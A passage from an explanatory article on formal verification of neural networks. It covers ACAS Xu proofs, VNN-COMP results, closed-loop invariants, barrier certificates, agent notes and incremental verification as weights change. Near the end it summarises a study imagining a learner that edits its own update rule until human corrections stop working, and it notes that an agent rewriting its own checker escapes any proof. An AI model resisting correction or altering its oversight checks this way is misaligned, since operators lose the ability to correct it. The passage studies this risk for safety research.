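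An earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not cover every combination of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex could cover whole ranges of them. It proved, for 42 of the networks, that certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead never lead to "clear of conflict". Across those networks, the proofs took about 8 hours for one such property and 3.5 hours for another. Proving a different property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on four more.

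Some of the properties were false. One counterexample confirmed a disagreement between a network and the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

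These proofs cover single pieces of advice, and whether an aircraft that follows them stays clear throughout a flight is a separate question.

### How far the tools have come

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers each year. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

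Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. When tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it, with special rules for cases that depend on rounding.

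Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, yet they earn the same points as proofs when they are right. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

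The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It automatically adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds, much as choosing s = ½ did in the example. In the regular track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One answer counted as wrong, and 208 instances remained open. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of very small networks, and without it the share settled falls to 91%.

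Here is how the winner did on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
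| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft networks are now easy to check. Three tools settled all 186 instances in under two minutes each, including the properties on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. Even networks that encode 3-SAT formulas are manageable when they are small. Four tools correctly answered all 100 that the organisers included, which had up to 100 variables each.

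The number of parameters (weights and constants) does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, yet the competition's winner failed on 77 of their 200 instances. This is partly because the benchmark's proposers removed the instances that simple bound propagation could settle, and partly because transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 instances. But the proposers had also removed every instance for which they could find a counterexample, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof.

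Nobody proved any property of the traffic sign networks, whose internal signals take only the values +1 and −1. Even on image classifiers trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each image. A more accurate network can also be harder to prove things about. Widening one of these classifiers raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of test images with a proven correct answer from 66.0% to 60.3%.

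The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58 and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, an error less dangerous than a false proof. To catch false proofs, the organisers include a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the winner's one wrong answer was on that benchmark. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no wrong answers. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

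### What the proofs are about

In 2021, as the textbook noted, most work on verifying networks concerned small changes to images, and robustness to such changes is still the most common kind of property in the competition. A classifier is locally robust at an image x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from x's by at most δ. For the vision transformers, δ is 1/255 of the full brightness range. Another benchmark covers the shift in an image when a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Each such proof applies only to one image and its near-copies.

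The regions can be much larger when a network has few inputs. The aircraft properties cover wide ranges of distance and speed because there are only five inputs, and some control benchmarks cover every state of a system with two to six variables. Proof is hard when the network and the region are both large. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which requires that small changes have small effects at every input. The proof has to compare two copies of the network over all inputs, and they managed it only for small networks.

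A language model poses both difficulties. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) draws on methods for spreading a model over many processors, which engineers had developed by 2020 to train language models with billions of parameters. One of those methods was meant for models with a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has. The number of possible inputs is an even bigger obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 pieces, and a proof about "any prompt" has to cover them all.

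The benchmark closest to a claim about honesty is safeNLP. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and part of the benchmark concerns recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts a sentence and its paraphrases into points, each a list of 30 numbers. The verifier draws a box around these points and checks whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 instances, but the property was false in 662 of them. A violation may lie at a point that corresponds to no actual sentence, and a new paraphrase may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

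A successful proof here covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers or the chatbot's reply. The classifier could correctly recognise the question "Are you a robot?" and the chatbot could still answer untruthfully. To prove "never deceives anyone" by these methods, someone would have to express deception as a condition on the network's output numbers. But the same words can be honest or deceptive, depending on the facts and on what the listener already believes.

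### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of why the network behaves well. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, might supply that explanation. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. The transformers used only attention, the operation that determines how much each item in the input contributes to the result.

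Suppose each input has K = 4 whole numbers from 0 to 63. A proof by exhaustion runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. If the network works by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can instead use the weights to bound how much more attention a larger number receives than a smaller one, taking two or three numbers at a time. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three. With K = 10, exhaustion would need more than 10¹⁸ runs, but the number of combinations of three would stay the same.

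Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. They could also grade an explanation of the network by the bound it produced, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. But they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about how the network processes the items it attends to, and they used a toy task.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, even though this remainder may look like random noise. Suppose a result is the product of several factors, each known to within 10%. The result could be too large by a third after three factors and by a factor of 117 after 50, although random errors would mostly cancel out. The remainder's effect can be calculated exactly, but that brings back the long computation that the explanation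 was meant to replace.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Such guarantees could not prove that something will never happen, because that claim must hold in every case. Their existing proofs are also weaker than such a claim, because they bound average accuracy. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy on 16.8 million inputs would still allow almost 17,000 errors, and the forbidden action could be among them.

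*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test for explanations. A verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and computes a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A good explanation should make the bound tight and the computation short. On this account, a useful bound generally requires an explanation in terms of causes and mechanisms.

An explanation can support such a proof only if it holds throughout the region of inputs that the proof covers, but researchers often establish it only for single inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to establish explanations for whole regions in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. To show that one word always receives the most attention, it is enough to show that every other word's score stays lower, which avoids bounding a more complicated step that turns scores into proportions.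 The researchers could distinguish two attention heads, which are separate units of attention within a layer, when they fitted the regions to sets of paraphrases, but not when they allowed equal changes in every direction. Larger models such as GPT-2 rescale their signals before computing attention, which introduces an error into a calculation that is exact for BERT-tiny. They also have more layers, so the description of the region must not grow with each one.

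## Extending the proof to all future time

A proof that bounds a network's output covers only one decision, but in use, each action changes the network's next input. For example, a steering network might provably never turn the wheel by more than two degrees at a time, but the car would still leave a straight road if the network turned the wheel two degrees to the left every time. A proof that a system will never do something has to cover the whole loop, in which the network acts, its surroundings respond, and the result becomes its next input. Engineers call checking the network alone open-loop verification, and checking it together with its surroundings closed-loop verification.

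### Induction on a single number

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, x is its distance in metres to the right of the centre line, and any distance beyond 1 metre on either side is forbidden. At each step a network reads x and outputs a correction u. The robot's next position is

x′ = 0.9x + u

A verifier has shown that |u| ≤ 0.1 for every x between −1 and 1, and the robot starts in that range. Then

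|x′| ≤ 0.9·|x| + |u| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

The condition |x| ≤ 1 is therefore an invariant. The verifier checked only a single decision, and induction extends the result to all future time. The bound on u holds only while x stays in range, and x stays in range only because of the bound on u. The argument isn't circular, because each step relies only on the step before it.

Now suppose an uneven floor adds a disturbance d of up to 0.05 in either direction, so that x′ = 0.9x + u + d. From |x| ≤ 1, we can prove only that |x′| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.05, so the proof fails. The robot may still be safe, because it crosses the line only if the network steers outwards when the robot is already near the edge. The bound |u| ≤ 0.1 does not rule this out because it does not restrict the direction of steering.

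The wider range |x| ≤ 1.5 is an invariant, since 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.5, but it includes forbidden positions, and the verifier would have to check u again over that range. The original invariant would hold again if the verifier could show that |u| ≤ 0.05. It would also hold if the verifier could show only that u ≤ 0.95 − 0.9x on the right-hand side, with the mirror image on the left. This weaker condition restricts the network only when the robot is more than about 94 centimetres from the centre.

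### Reachable sets

Somebody has to think of an invariant, whereas a computer can work out reachable sets mechanically. Let R₀ be the set of starting states, D the set of possible disturbances, and f one full step of the loop, including the network. Then

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, d) : x in Rₜ, d in D }

If none of the sets R₀ to R_T contains a forbidden state, the forbidden action can't occur in the first T steps. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools compute simpler sets that enclose them. A proof that uses these enclosing sets is still valid, but any excess in one set carries over into the next.

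For example, let x′ = x + u and let the network output u = −0.5x, so that each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, a tool that records only intervals calculates that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps it reaches almost 58 in each direction, while the true value is within 0.001 of zero. Better tools track how u depends on x, but some error remains. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, these compounding errors limit closed-loop tools to a finite period. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) notes that this period is typically a matter of seconds, although the safety of a car's cruise control shouldn't depend on the length of the trip.

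The calculation can stop when a computed set fits inside the one before it, because the earlier set is then an invariant. This happens at the first step for the robot on the even floor.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and separates the starting states from the forbidden ones. For a system that moves continuously according to dx/dt = f(x), Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

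1. B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the sum of (∂B/∂xᵢ)·fᵢ(x) over all the state's variables is negative.

The sum in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. For the system to get from a starting state to a forbidden one, B would have to rise through 0, but B is always falling whenever it equals 0. Time doesn't appear in the conditions, so nobody has to compute the system's future states to check them.

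One example is the system dx/dt = −x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5 and B(x) = x² − 1. The rate of change of B is 2x(−x + u), which is at most −2 + 1 = −1 when x is 1 or −1, so no path that starts between −1 and 1 ever leaves that range. A machine that moves in discrete steps could jump over the boundary without landing on it, so the third condition becomes that if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 at the next state x′. For the robot in the corridor, B(x) = |x| − 1 works.

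A control barrier function establishes something weaker, that a safe action is always available. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. By their convention B is positive on the safe side, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 the function must satisfy

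∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇B(x)·g(x)u] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here ∇B is the list of B's slopes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, at least one permitted action must not lower B. Further inside, the action may lower B, but only at a limited rate. The formula doesn't guarantee that the network will pick such an action.

### Certificates that are themselves networks

People can find certificates by hand for simple systems. For others, researchers now train a second network to serve as B. They usually train it on sample states, then use a verifier to search for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, they add it to the samples and resume training.

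Kranzlmüller and colleagues merged the two stages. They train on whole sets of states, and their measure of error adds up how far the computed bounds fall short of each condition. An error of zero therefore proves that the conditions hold. They tested this on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using certificate networks with layers of only five to ten units. All ten runs on each system succeeded, and the average time per system ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On one system with eight variables, the new method averaged one second, while the established tool FOSSIL averaged 48 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. FOSSIL was much faster on some others, including the one that took the new method 19 seconds. The size of network needed depended more on how complicated the motion was than on the number of variables.

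The main obstacle to larger certificates is checking them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that a ReLU network has no defined slope at its bends, so verifiers can't apply the usual third condition there and need a different test. Vertovec and colleagues extended straight-line bounds from a network's output to its slopes, which let them verify larger certificates than general-purpose logic solvers can handle.

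The networks in proofs about all future time are still far smaller than the largest networks whose single decisions verifiers can check. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included a set of neural certificates for control systems with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another benchmark, with 275 parameters, concerned whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. Its proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

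A certificate also depends on the list of forbidden states. If someone parks a trolley in the robot's corridor, more positions become forbidden, and the old B may be negative at some of them. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the certificate and the controller only near the new obstacle, without retraining from scratch. The guarantee covers the changed situation only once the repair is complete.

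### Aircraft that follow the advice

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the loop can matter. Katz and colleagues had proved several properties of the networks' individual pieces of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that an aircraft following the advice would never come too close to another.

The analysis generously assumes that the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the advised aircraft obeys immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The networks give new advice once a second, and the analysis checks for collisions at the same rate. It counts a collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

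The search ran backwards from the collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 small sets by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the vertical gap was closing. For each set, their program did the following:

1. It computed every state one second earlier from which the given advice would lead into the set.
2. It rounded those states to points on a grid, ran the networks at each point, and kept the states where they really would give that advice.
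3. It repeated the process from the remaining states.

If no states remain, no encounter of any length can end in that set. If the program gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision. Rounding the inputs leaves finitely many grid points, so the program can run the networks at all of them instead of bounding their outputs. But any proof then applies only to a system that also rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed each suspected collision on the original networks without rounding.

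The attempt to prove safety usually failed within a minute, with collisions that the original networks also produced. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft had already left the intruder's path, and the advice turned it back |
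| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different heights, and the advice to turn right continued until they met |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn |

In the first encounter, the network reacted at the earliest possible moment. Proving that it always orders a turn would not have prevented the collision, because the system's range was too short for an aircraft that slow. In the second, the aircraft would not have collided without the safety system. Bak and Tran suspect that the collision in the fourth was due to how the networks receive the angle to the intruder. When the intruder passes directly behind, the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved.

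Random testing would probably have missed the stranger cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft flew at the same height, but only 0.07 when they started at different heights, so most of those batches contained none. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

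The method did yield a proof for cases where the aircraft's own speed is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the system with rounded inputs. It also checks the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

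### Reusing an invariant that people have proved

Teuber and colleagues obtain guarantees for unlimited time in two steps. First, people prove that any controller preserves an invariant if it chooses only from a list of permitted actions. They do this in a logic designed for machines that mix program steps with continuous motion. A verifier then checks that the network's choice is on the list in every state that satisfies the invariant. This second step is the familiar problem of checking a single decision, and the first proof extends the result to all future time.

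Teuber and colleagues' running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. If v is the closing speed and b the strongest braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2b) before the car stops closing in. At 10 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres, so a suitable invariant must keep the gap larger than this. Standard network verifiers can't check this condition directly because they accept only linear conditions, and this one contains the square of v. Teuber and colleagues' tool therefore replaces the curve with straight pieces, then checks any apparent violation against the exact condition.

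They applied it to networks with 270 ReLUs from a related aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system uses a different network depending on its previous advice. They examined eight of these networks for intruders in level flight, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advice. Two were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each, and the other six were unsafe. In one case the network advised a climbing aircraft to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Because the system changes networks when its advice changes, a flight that begins under a safe network may continue under an unsafe one. A less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders also found failures in the two networks proved safe for level flight.

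Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in wind. The network performed very well on average, but their tool proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Networks with memory

Unlike the networks discussed so far, a recurrent network has a memory, because some of the values it computes at one step become inputs at the next. In a simple version, hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), where x is the new input, h is the memory, tanh is a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and W, U and b are fixed. An invariant for a recurrent network has to cover the memory as well as the surroundings.

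Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller behaves well while its memory h is between −1 and 1. If the controller keeps a running total, h′ = h + x, and x is 0.01 at every step, then h starts at 0 and passes 1 after about a hundred steps, and the proof no longer applies. If instead h′ = 0.9h + 0.1x and |x| ≤ 1, then |h| ≤ 1 is an invariant, meaning that if h starts between −1 and 1 it stays there, so the proof applies at every future step.

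In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers can have unlimited precision and it can run for as many steps as it needs. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the construction stores the Turing machine's whole memory in a few units as two stacks, which are lists that change only at the top. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and the other holds the tape to the right. To simulate a move along the tape, the network takes a symbol off one stack and adds it to the other.

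A single number q can hold a stack of bits b₁, b₂ and so on, with b₁ at the top:

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

A stack with 1 above 0 becomes q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The top bit is 4q − 2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Here 4q − 2 is 1.25, which clips to 1. Removing that bit gives 4q − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack that contains only 0. Adding a bit b gives q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Network units can do all of these steps, which use only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers and clipping.

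If such a network takes a forbidden action exactly when the machine it simulates halts, deciding whether it will ever take that action is the halting problem, so no algorithm can settle the question for every recurrent network with unlimited precision. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reviews the result that weights with infinitely many digits would make a network more powerful than a Turing machine.

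*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) calls both of Siegelmann and Sontag's assumptions unrealistic. Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits of q, so a number with 32 binary digits can hold at most 16 bits. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that recurrent networks in practice have finite precision and do a fixed amount of work per symbol, so they can do no more than a finite-state machine. The question is therefore decidable, as it is for any finite machine, but a memory of 1,000 units with 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16,000 possible contents.

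### Agents that keep notes

A language model that saves notes to a file and reads them later also has a memory, even though its weights stay fixed. If the file can grow without limit and the agent can run indefinitely, verifying such agents is undecidable in general, as it is for Turing machines. Limiting the file's size makes the problem decidable, but there are usually still too many possible notes to check one by one.

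Let n be the notes in the agent's file and x the rest of the input. The agent's action is f(x, n), and its next notes are g(x, n). A proof that f is safe when the file is empty covers only the time before the agent first writes something. To cover all future time, someone has to find a set S of acceptable notes such that the file starts in S, no input can lead from notes in S to notes outside it, and no input combined with notes in S produces the forbidden action. For example, writing a password into the file may be harmless at the time but make a forbidden login possible a week later. S must therefore exclude some notes because of what the agent would do after reading them, and nobody has a general way to identify those notes when they are free text.

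A designer can make the problem easier by restricting the notes. If a delivery robot may record only a room number from 1 to 500 and whether the parcel has arrived, there are 1,000 possible notes, and a verifier can check each one separately. However, this restriction removes most of what makes free-text notes useful. Alternatively, the proof can rely on something that holds whatever the notes contain, such as the agent having no connection to the lock it must not open. If other people or programs can write to the file, the proof's premises must also cover what they might write.

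## Keeping a guarantee while learning changes the weights

A learning system, like the lift, has fixed rules and a changing state, which includes its weights. Learning therefore doesn't make a proof impossible in principle, but the proof must cover every weight setting that any history of experience could produce.

As with an agent's notes, keeping the guarantee requires an invariant. Here, the invariant is a set of weight settings that learning never leaves, each of which rules out the forbidden action.

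### Fifty safe updates

Suppose a system outputs y = w·x, where the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the forbidden action occurs when y exceeds 1. The weight w starts at 0.5, and each update moves it by at most 0.01. After n updates, neither w nor y can exceed 0.5 + 0.01n. The guarantee therefore lasts for 50 updates, or five seconds at ten updates a second. The 51st update could raise w to 1.01, and the input x = 1 would then produce a forbidden output.

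Teaching the system only permitted outputs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a trainer repeatedly presents x = 0.5 and teaches the system to answer 0.9, which requires a weight of 1.8. The output may stay below 1 throughout the lessons, but y will be 1.8 the first time the system receives x = 1.

A programmer can make the guarantee permanent by adding a limit to the learning rule, so that w stops at 1 or −1 whenever an update would take it further. Then |w| ≤ 1 is an invariant, and y can never exceed 1 whatever the system experiences. But the system can't learn the trainer's lesson, because its largest possible output at x = 0.5 is now 0.5. If inputs above 0.5 never occur in practice, the limit prevents the system from learning a harmless skill.

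In the example, the existing proof already covers the new value when learning changes w. It also covers every history of inputs, as Jilk requires, without anyone having to list them. Jilk argues that the burden of proof returns with every modification. Jilk would like an automatic verifier to check each new version of an agent, much as software developers use continuous integration to build and test each new version of a program automatically. Since no verifier can work for every agent, people would have to prove each version safe by hand. This fairly describes what happens when a programmer edits the rule that limits w, but not when learning changes w itself.

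### Verifying each new version

For a large network, there may be no known simple limit on the weights that keeps it safe. The most direct alternative is to verify every new version. A small change in the weights often leaves much of the old proof usable, so incremental verification reuses that part to save effort.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses branch-and-bound proofs when a network changes. Such a proof repeatedly splits the problem into cases, which form a tree. IVAN starts from the old tree's final cases, computes new bounds for them, and splits a case further only if its bound is too loose. It also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. In a small example from the paper, a verifier starting from scratch computes nine bounds, while IVAN computes three. The result is still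 a proof because IVAN computes every bound from the new weights.

The researchers tested IVAN on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 units, after rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as checking the rounded networks from scratch. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it was 3.8 times as fast. The speedup was largest for properties that were hard to check. For example, one property of the 512-unit classifier took 75.5 seconds to check from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN.

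Larger changes to the weights reduced the benefit. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%, and measured IVAN's speed relative to starting afresh:

| Classifier | Units | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
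| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

A value below 1 means that reuse made verification slower, because the old splits no longer suited the network.

A later tool, Olive, first examines the cases most likely to contain a violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, tested it on 1,445 problems. They altered networks of 512 to 6,756 units by rounding the weights or setting up to 12% of the weights to zero. On one altered network, Olive was about 35 times as fast as starting afresh. But its large gains come from stopping as soon as it finds a violation. To prove that a network never violates a property, Olive has to rule out a violation in every case, and it is then only about as fast as IVAN, which was on average 1.6 to 3.6 times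 as fast as starting afresh in these tests.

Reuse can also help answer several questions about one unchanged network, which is the aim of *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). How much it helps depends strongly on the problem, according to the paper. For some related problems, such as tracking a changing graph, worst-case results show that much of the recomputation may be unavoidable.

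IVAN and Olive were both tested on networks that had been altered once, rather than on networks that were still learning. Learning often changes the weights only slightly at each step, which makes it easier to reuse work from the previous proof. But a network that is updated a million times still needs a million proofs, even if reuse makes each one two or three times faster.

### Confining learning to a verified region

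A single proof can cover many versions if it treats the weights as unknown within limits. Ugare and colleagues give a formula for the case where only the last layer's weights change. Suppose the property requires some weighted sum of the outputs to be at least 0, and the verifier has proved that it is at least m. Let C be the list of numbers that weight the outputs, and let R be the greatest possible length of the list of signals entering the last layer. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The old proof then still works for any change to the last layer whose length is at most

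δ = m / (‖C‖·R)

where ‖C‖ is the length of C. A change of length δ can lower the weighted sum by at most δ·‖C‖·R, which is exactly the margin m. The same calculation works for y = w·x. At w = 0.5, the output stays at least 0.5 below the forbidden range and the signal is never larger than 1, so δ is 0.5. That is the distance w can travel in 50 updates.

The permitted changes can be very small in a bigger network. If the margin is 2, ‖C‖ is 1 and R is 40, then δ is 0.05. If the last layer has 1,000 weights and they all change by the same amount, each can change by only about 0.0016.

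Ugare and colleagues used the formula to explain when an old proof needs no further splitting, but a designer could also use it to limit learning. The designer would freeze the earlier layers and pull the last layer back whenever an update would move it more than δ from its verified weights. The guarantee would then be permanent, but the system could learn only new ways to combine what its earlier layers already compute.

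Letting earlier layers learn makes the safe region harder to describe. Suppose y = w₂·w₁·x, with x again between −1 and 1. A setting of the weights is safe when their product is between −1 and 1. The settings (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are both safe, but halfway between them both weights are 2.125 and their product is about 4.5. Any box or ball that contains both safe settings also contains this unsafe one. A verified region with such a simple shape must therefore leave out some safe settings, and the system can't learn anything that requires them.

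A wide region also makes the bounds looser. A ReLU that is always active at one weight setting and always inactive at another is undecided over the whole region. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a similar trade-off for different inputs to a fixed network. Their method stores a template, which is a box of possible signals partway through the network that the verifier has already proved lead to outputs with the required property. If the signals for a new question fall inside the box, the verifier can stop there. A wider template covers more questions but leaves more units undecided, so the proof from it may fail.

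Templates helped some test networks with seven layers of 200 units much more than others, and sometimes slowed verification. A new tool that omits templates where they are unlikely to help was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. Like a template, a proof for a whole region of weights probably has to balance being general enough to cover many cases with being tight enough to prove the property.

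### Checking an update before it takes effect

The safe region needn't have a simple shape if a verifier checks each update. The learning rule proposes new weights, and the system adopts them only if the verifier proves the property for them. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe, and nobody has to predict what the system will learn. For y = w₂·w₁·x, the check would accept both (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) and reject the unsafe setting between them.

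For a real network, each check requires a proof. IVAN, one of the incremental tools, took 16.3 seconds to settle 83 easy properties of the 512-unit digit classifier, each about small changes to one image. Training can make many updates in that time, so a designer would probably group them and check only the result. The checker must also reject any update that it can't settle in the time allowed. A network that is hard to verify might then stop learning altogether, even if all the rejected updates were safe.

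Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts acting before the check is complete, it acts for a while without a guarantee. He describes halting the system after each change until the check is done. Halting is often unnecessary, because the old version still has its proof and can keep acting while the verifier checks a copy with the new weights. This slows learning but keeps the system in service.

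For a system that acts over time, the switch between versions must be checked as well as each version on its own. Suppose the robot in the corridor has a controller that keeps it within 1 metre of the centre line. A new controller is safe if the robot starts within half a metre of the line, but steers outwards from anywhere further away. Each controller is safe from its own starting positions, but if the switch happens when the robot is 90 centimetres from the line, the new controller may drive it over the edge. The check must therefore show either that both controllers preserve the same invariant, or that the robot's state at the switch is safe for the new controller.

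A version can also pass the check but be harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a certificate for an agent's current behaviour doesn't cover the learner that will produce its later behaviour. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually edits its update rule until corrections have almost no effect. Its behaviour may look as good as before, even though its operators can no longer change it. Their proposals include "two-gate update policies" for deciding which edits to accept, and protected capacity for learning from future corrections.

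If every later update must pass the same checker, and that checker is sound, the forbidden action stays excluded even when corrections no longer work. But the agent must be unable to change the checker. If an update can rewrite it, the checker is part of the changing state, and the proof must cover every form it could take.

### A theorem about self-modification

A 2026 single-author preprint by Gumbau Mezquita contains a theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system's safety status survives one step of self-modification. The theorem seems to rule out lasting guarantees for systems that modify themselves.

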